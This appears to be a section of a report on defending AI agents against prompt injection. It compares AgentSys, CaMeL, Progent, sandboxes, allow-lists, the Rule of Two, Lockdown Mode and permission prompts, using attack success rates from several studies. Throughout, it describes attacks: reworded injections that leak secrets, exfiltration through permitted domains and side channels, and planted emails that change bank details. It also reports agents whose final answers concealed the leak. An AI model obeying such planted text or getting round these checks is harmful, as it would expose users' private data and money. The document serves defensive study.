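A fixed plan still leaves the mail assistant exposed in one way. If the manager asks it to reply to a stranger's email, hidden text in that email could make the assistant look up extra information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. Every action would match the plan, which already includes a search and a reply to that address. A rule about who may read the information could stop this, unlike a rule about which tools to call.

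### AgentSys and its worker agents

AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, lets the agent keep changing its plan as it works. Before each tool call, the main agent specifies the information it needs, such as a list of names and email addresses. A temporary worker agent extracts that information from the tool's output and is then deleted, so the raw text never enters the main agent's context window. A worker may call further tools, but if a call could change something outside the system, another language model first checks whether it fits the user's request. If the model rejects the call, AgentSys removes anything resembling an instruction from the text and tries again.

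Wen and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare AgentSys with other defences, including Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes from the user's request. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate (share of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
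| Progent | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentSys with worker agents only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% |

AgentSys completed as many tasks as the undefended agent, perhaps because a shorter context window helps a small model stay on task. Most of the protection comes from keeping raw text away from the main agent. Without that separation, attacks succeeded in 8.6% of cases even with the other checks in place (last row).

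AgentSys keeps its flexibility by accepting weaker separation than CaMeL's. The main agent reads the values that workers return, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field may still contain an attacker's words. Software checks only that a worker's answer is valid JSON, a standard data format. The model that judges workers' actions doesn't review the main agent's calls, so nothing further would check an instruction that got through in a text field. Wen and colleagues report that AgentSys also held up against adaptive attacks, but the evidence for its security is still measured attack success rates rather than a guarantee.

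### Adaptive attacks on rules outside the model

The filters in *The Attacker Moves Second* also had excellent results before they faced adaptive attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that confidence in CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and similar systems rested mostly on static tests. They then tried an adaptive attack on Progent. Ordinary code enforces Progent's rules, but a language model writes them and may loosen them during the task. The attack tried to get this model to permit a harmful action by presenting it as a routine step that was already authorised.

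The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Averaged over three applications, fixed attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten template and didn't refine it through repeated attempts. They suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey in the first place. In one of the three applications, no attack worked even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of design, though they present the result cautiously.

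*AutoDojo* ran a harder test, in which a language model revised each attack over six rounds. Against GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. DRIFT uses a language model to judge, while the agent runs, whether instructions conflict with the user's task. The revised attacks raised the success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *AutoDojo* concludes that adaptive attacks gain more where a defence relies on a model's judgement at run time. Rephrasing an attack can't defeat CaMeL's labels if the policies are correct. The success rates against Progent and DRIFT are far below those that adaptive attacks achieved against filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but those attacks had 800 attempts rather than six rounds.

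### What a guarantee covers

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same software checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any two values of the private data that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable. Noninterference would be too strict for many of these agents, because some are supposed to reveal private data, such as an assistant that answers meeting requests by saying when its user is free.

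Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence", in which software withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could use before the model first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. The agent is then relatively secure whatever the text contains. If the assistant instead reads a stranger's email, then the contract, and only then loses the ability to send, an instruction planted in the email can take effect before that ability is withdrawn.

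The proof assumes that each planted instruction causes a single tool call and that the secret doesn't affect when the model obeys. It also assumes that displaying a reply has no effect an attacker can observe, such as loading an image. EchoLeak violated this last assumption. The proofs don't cover attacks that cause harm without leaking data, mistakes by the planner, or search engines run by the attacker. They also exclude agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, such as AgentSys and most general assistants.

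Even within those limits, "secure" can mean less than it seems. A system that refuses every action is relatively secure. An agent that sends an entire secret to an attacker is also relatively secure if the reference agent would have answered a single yes-or-no guess about that secret. This is because the attacker could have distinguished any two possible secrets with some such guess. Dongol defines a stricter version of relative security that rules out this second case.

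User approval can also fail, depending on what exactly the user approves. If the manager reads a draft and then approves "the next email", a planted instruction can make the agent send a different email. This uses up the approval, so the manager's own reply is never sent. Approving the exact text and recipient prevents this, though an attacker who can time the emails may still learn whether a secret is identical to the approved reply.

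Somebody also has to write the security policies. DeepMind's researchers list this among CaMeL's limitations, along with the risk that users who see too many approval requests will agree to all of them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about such policies. Progent reduces the work by having a language model write them, but attackers could then try to deceive that model.

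The designs are least satisfactory when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads, as when the manager tells it to do what Priya asks. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much they let outside text determine what the agent does. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases where the user had specified everything and in 87.5% where the user had left the choice of action to a document, such as a to-do list. With Progent, DRIFT or a third system, ROPE, the rate was at most 11% for every kind of task. But Progent and DRIFT often achieved this by allowing only tools that read, which would also prevent the agent from carrying out legitimate items on the list. AgentDojo has only four tasks that leave the choice of action to a document, so the exact rates for them are uncertain. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks of this kind the deepest open problem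 for these defences. The usual solution is to ask the user, but the user may not know whether the email really came from Priya.

CaMeL also doesn't prevent manipulated answers, which DeepMind explicitly excluded from CaMeL's aims. If a stranger's email makes the quarantined model write a misleading summary, no tool call breaks a rule. The manager might read in the summary that a supplier has changed its bank account, and then pay the new account themselves.

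Data can still escape through side channels, and even a single leaked bit could reveal whether a company intends to sign a contract. DeepMind's researchers demonstrated two side channels against CaMeL, one of which uses errors that an attacker provokes. For example, if a plan stops with an error only when a private value is above some threshold, an outsider who expects a message from a later step can treat its absence as evidence that the value is above the threshold. FIDES has a similar gap because its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers data that the agent sends but not what an observer can infer from which tools it calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues chose this guarantee because they considered a stronger one, full noninterference, too restrictive.

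## Experiments on restricting data access and outward connections

A company can also keep an ordinary agent and limit what the agent can access. Software can withhold data and tools that a task doesn't need, refuse connections to unknown destinations, or hold a message until someone approves it. These limits are simpler than designs such as CaMeL, and companies already use most of them on conventional software. In experiments, they stop many attacks that deceive the model. They fail when an attacker can misuse a permitted tool or website, and when people approve requests without reading them.

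### Permissions, sandboxes and allow-lists

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its job requires. An agent's job changes with every request, so its permissions should change too. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends issuing a token for each task that records the task's purpose and who requested it. The agent's software then exchanges the token for credentials that soon expire and work only for a particular resource and action. A mail assistant summarising the morning's messages would get no credential for the contract folder, so it couldn't open the contract even if a stranger's email led it to try.

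A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a program can use. A coding agent in a sandbox without network access can read a project and run its tests, but it can't send the code to anyone. Credentials can also be kept outside the sandbox. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that they then can't leak from it, whatever goes wrong inside. However, Anthropic warns that an agent with any outgoing connections can leak whatever it can read. In one configuration of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, some tools also run outside the sandbox.

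If the agent needs some connections, an allow-list can limit their destinations. Images and links need separate controls, because the program that displays an answer may load them automatically. That program can block all outside images. For links, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that stop an agent from automatically fetching any address that isn't already in a public index. An address that an attacker made up to carry stolen text, such as part of a contract, wouldn't be in the index.

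### A test of narrow permissions

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) measured how much least privilege helps on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks. The agent ran GPT-4o-mini and could call only the functions its operating system granted it. In one condition it was granted every function, and in the other only those used in the benchmark's own solution to the task.

| | Every function | Only the task's functions |
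|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Attack success rate (share of runs) | 48% | 7% |

Under attack, the model was still often deceived and made 2,095 calls to functions it didn't have, all of which the system refused. Every successful attack used only functions the task needed. About half used the payment function, which the agent needed to pay the user's bill, to send money to the attacker. To stop those attacks, software would have to check who receives the money as well as which function the agent calls.

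Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when every function was available and in 67 when only the restricted set was. A more persuasive attack might therefore raise the 7% success rate to about 27% in these cases, but probably not much further.

The share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%. This difference was not statistically significant, but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss. The permissions were also a best case, because Alhindi took them from a known solution. A company that has to set permissions before it knows the task would probably grant more.

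### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The rule requires a person's approval or another reliable check for any agent that needs all three. Unlike the trifecta, it covers harmful changes as well as leaks, so it would apply to the vending machine whose prices an attacker cut.

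The table applies the rule to two agents. The mail column and the first coding entry follow Meta's examples.

| What the developer removes | Mail agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only messages from trusted senders | It reads only material by known authors |
| Private data | It works in a test environment with no sensitive mail | It works on public code, without company credentials |
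| Freedom to act or communicate | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It drafts changes, and a person decides whether to merge or publish them |

A mail agent is of little use to the manager without private data, and it can't summarise strangers' messages if it ignores them, so the practical choice is usually to restrict sending. A team using a coding agent has more options, because it can often do without outsiders' text or withhold secrets from the agent.

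An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. The change has to be permanent because text planted on a web page may still be in the context window.

The rule is easy to break by accident when several agents work together. Alhindi built a team of five agents to process invoices. Each agent followed the rule on its own, but the one that read email could pass text to others that saw private records and could act. A note planted in a supplier's email asked for a change to the supplier's bank details. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the agent changed the account. No money went to the attacker during the test, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. The email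 appeared to come from the supplier's usual address, so a list of trusted senders would not have stopped it.

Alhindi had found this route before running the team of agents, by tracing which agents could pass text to which. Replacing the email agent with an ordinary program that extracted four fields from each invoice stopped the note in all 40 runs. This wouldn't work for a customer's letter, which has no fixed fields.

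### Six models and a secret

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared filters, training and limits in one laboratory. Each agent received a fake secret and an instruction to send it only to one trusted site. The user then asked for a summary of a web page that an attacker had written. The agent chose once whether to finish with a summary or send data to an address, and simulated tools recorded the request without sending anything. A trial counted as a leak only if the agent leaked the secret after reading the attacker's page but not after reading a clean version.

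One set of attacks used ten kinds of instructions that were either plainly worded or crudely hidden. Most attacks in the other set were designed to cause the same leak, but they presented it as a routine part of the task or made the attacker's site look like the trusted one.

| Model | Leaks, plain attacks | Leaks, reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
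| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

A company that had tried only the plain attacks on GPT-4o would have seen no leaks in 200 trials. The 40% depends heavily on the wordings chosen, so it is not a general failure rate either. Five rewrites of one successful attack had success rates that ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. But when Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new attacks from scratch, all 130 trials failed. A working attack is therefore valuable to anyone who obtains a copy, much like the attacks that transferred between models in the Gray Swan competition.

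The developer's instruction to keep the secret made little difference. In a repeat of the GPT-4o test, reworded attacks leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials with the instruction and 38.1% without it. A broader instruction that forbade sending the secret in any form stopped all 120 attempts. When the researchers listed specific forbidden actions but left out the general phrase, the leak rate rose to 48.8%.

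GPT-4o-mini also did well as a filter. Given a description of what to look for, it flagged all 80 attacked pages and none of the clean ones. Rahman and Kim call this result an upper bound because they had tailored the description to these attacks and nobody tried to hide an attack from the filter.

### Which defences stopped the leak

Rahman and Kim compared training and limits on Llama 3.1 8B. They used different agent software for this test, so the rates can't be compared with those in the table of six models.

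| Defence | Leaks, reworded attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Web page placed in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Allow-list of destinations | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions. It worked as intended against a standard injection, resisting it in all 20 trials, while the undefended model obeyed every time. But its developers had trained it on text tasks, and the protection didn't carry over to an agent with a sending tool. There were 26 leaks in 80 trials with SecAlign, compared with 17 without it, but that difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that SecAlign made leaks more likely. The result also doesn't apply to SecPO, whose training used much stronger attacks.

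In the split design, the planner chose the tool call without seeing the page, and the reader summarised the page without access to the secret. The reported 90% utility is based on ten trials with clean pages, nine of which produced an adequate summary, and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The task also suited the design, because nothing on the page could change what the agent needed to do. CaMeL loses far more utility on tasks where the plan depends on what the agent reads.

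The allow-list would have produced zero leaks in any number of trials, because Rahman and Kim defined a leak as the secret going anywhere except the trusted site, and the list blocked every other site. The test also gave the agent no legitimate reason to contact another site, so it couldn't measure how much useful work the list would prevent.

Their test of a scanner for outgoing data was more informative. They used a set of attacks on GPT-4o, most of which had the agent disguise the secret. Without a scanner, 56.7% of the attacks succeeded, and with one that searched for the exact text, 50.0% did. An improved scanner that could undo the expected disguises stopped them all. But it missed 33.3% of attacks using three disguises it hadn't been written for, because one of the three got through every time. Glukhov and colleagues' proof predicts this weakness in filters that have to recognise content.

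*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for a small Qwen model, with 30 runs for each defence. Without a defence, the agent leaked data every time. Marking the page as untrusted didn't help, and adding a warning to the developer's instructions reduced the rate to 66.7%. Both together reduced it to 56.7%, while an allow-list reduced it to zero. The agent was still deceived with the allow-list in place, and tried to send the data in every run. Across 480 runs without defences, the agent's final answer gave no sign of the leak in 95% of the successful attacks, so users would rarely have noticed them.

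Both studies used models well behind the best available in late 2026, and newer ones would probably resist more of these attacks. When Rahman and Kim tested ChatGPT, none of their 48 attempts succeeded, although some of the same attacks always worked on GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. ChatGPT may have used a newer model, a filter or both. Forty-eight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.4%, and they checked only whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply. In their laboratory tests, the agent made only one decision per task, so an attacker couldn't split the secret across several requests, as some of the attacks by Lan and colleagues did.

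### Permitted sites that pass data on

An allow-list can fail to stop exfiltration when an attacker can receive data through a permitted site. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed connections only to listed domains, including Anthropic's. According to *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026), PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that a planted instruction could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload passed the destination check because the address was Anthropic's.

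InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic then added software that accepts only the credential issued for that session, so the agent can no longer use an attacker's account. InfoQ concludes that allowing a domain gives access to every function reachable through it. The approved Teams service in EchoLeak had the same flaw.

Any site where strangers can have accounts poses this problem. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let data out, but a coding agent without GitHub would be useless to many developers. A list of domains can't separate a company's own projects from an attacker's, so the software also has to check the account or project. Lan and colleagues add that attackers can use hacked sites, or trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere. Checking every address in a chain of redirects helps with those redirects, but not if the attacker stores the data on the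 trusted site itself.

Some tasks can't be limited to a short list of sites. An agent that researches a new supplier has to open sites that nobody could have named in advance. For this case, Meta suggests a browser with no saved logins and little private information beyond the user's request. That works unless the manager wants the agent to compare its research with the company's confidential bids. The agent could finish browsing, lose its connection and then open the bids, but it couldn't go back to the web to check something it found in them.

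### Users who approve everything

When an agent needs private data, outside text and a way to send data out, the usual safeguard is to ask the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some requests.

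In one experiment, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and the text of one permission prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

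Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and developers might be more careful with their own code. Even so, a control that misses more than four in five obvious dangers is a poor last defence against an attacker who has made the request look routine.

Other research suggests why people miss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files and found that user review contributed to 105. It attributed 80 of these to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that didn't make the effect of a command clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, found that users may not notice when their own oversight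 lapses.

Asking people for approval less often may therefore make each approval more useful. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argues for asking people to review only actions with large or uncertain effects. Sandboxing can reduce the number of requests, because an agent doesn't need approval for actions whose effects can't leave the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

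Another option is to replace the user with a classifier, but an attacker can try to deceive it. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it still missed 7% of the attacks written by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is little evidence that auto mode helped, because only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it. OpenAI's automatic reviewer reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

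### Lockdown Mode and the Frontier Model Forum

In February 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a setting that cuts off most of ChatGPT's outward channels. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says the setting restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off agent mode, the Deep Research tool and file downloads, and limits images in answers. OpenAI first offered it to organisations, then began extending it to personal accounts in June.

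Lockdown Mode uses fixed rules, which don't depend on ChatGPT recognising an attack. However, OpenAI warns on its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that planted text can still make an answer wrong and that data may still escape through connected apps. In company workspaces, administrators choose which apps remain available. The mode does not change the Codex coding agent's network access, for which developers can set a separate allow-list. OpenAI has not published attack success rates with the mode on and off, so its benefit has to be inferred from the channels it closes.

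Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praised the design because outward communication is the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, which it designed for people such as executives and security teams. This fits its statistical view of security, in which training and monitoring are enough for ordinary users and people with more at stake give up features for stronger protection.

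OpenAI's guide for companies relies more on fixed limits. In one example, a code repository contains text instructing an agent to install unapproved software and disable a security test. OpenAI calls instructions to the model a weak defence here and relies on rules that block the change. The agent may propose a fix but can't merge it. The guide says a reviewing model should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

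The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gave similar advice in a June 2026 brief. It says agent security should not rely on detection alone, and recommends limits on tools and actions that no text in the context window can override. For riskier uses, it suggests withholding one part of the trifecta. It also warns that approval prompts can create an "illusion of oversight" if users click through them. It doesn't recommend fixed limits alone, because they may reduce usefulness too much, and advises adding classifiers. The brief summarises industry practice and reports no experiments, but it shows that developers who invest heavily in training also advise customers not to depend on that training.

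### What the limits take away

The main argument against strict limits is that they remove the abilities people want agents for. Lockdown Mode disables agent mode, and a mail assistant that asks before every message saves the manager less time. O'Reilly argues that fixed permissions fail for general agents because nobody can list their tasks in advance. O'Reilly's alternative is to grant access for each action, but somebody still has to write the rules for granting it.

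Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new ability needs configuring. Users may also remove limits that get in their way. By June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of them had rules broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI's guide likewise warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards less governed tools, where the company may have no protection.

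Not using agents also means losing the work they could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused a year earlier. It argues that better safeguards have made failures less likely, while agents can now do so much that refusing them access means losing more work. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although developers who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

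This argument is strongest for general assistants and for mistakes that a company can undo, such as a bad code change. It is weaker for damage that can't be undone, such as a leaked contract, and for agents with narrow jobs. An invoice agent loses little if it can pay only registered suppliers, and a coding agent can often run its tests without network access.

Short-lived permissions could reduce the conflict by giving a general agent wide access over time but little at any one moment. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an open research question because many useful tasks recur. An assistant that updates a manager's calendar from the inbox every morning would need its permissions renewed each day. If the manager has to approve each renewal, it becomes another prompt to click through. If software renews the permissions automatically, a planted email can arrive while they are active.
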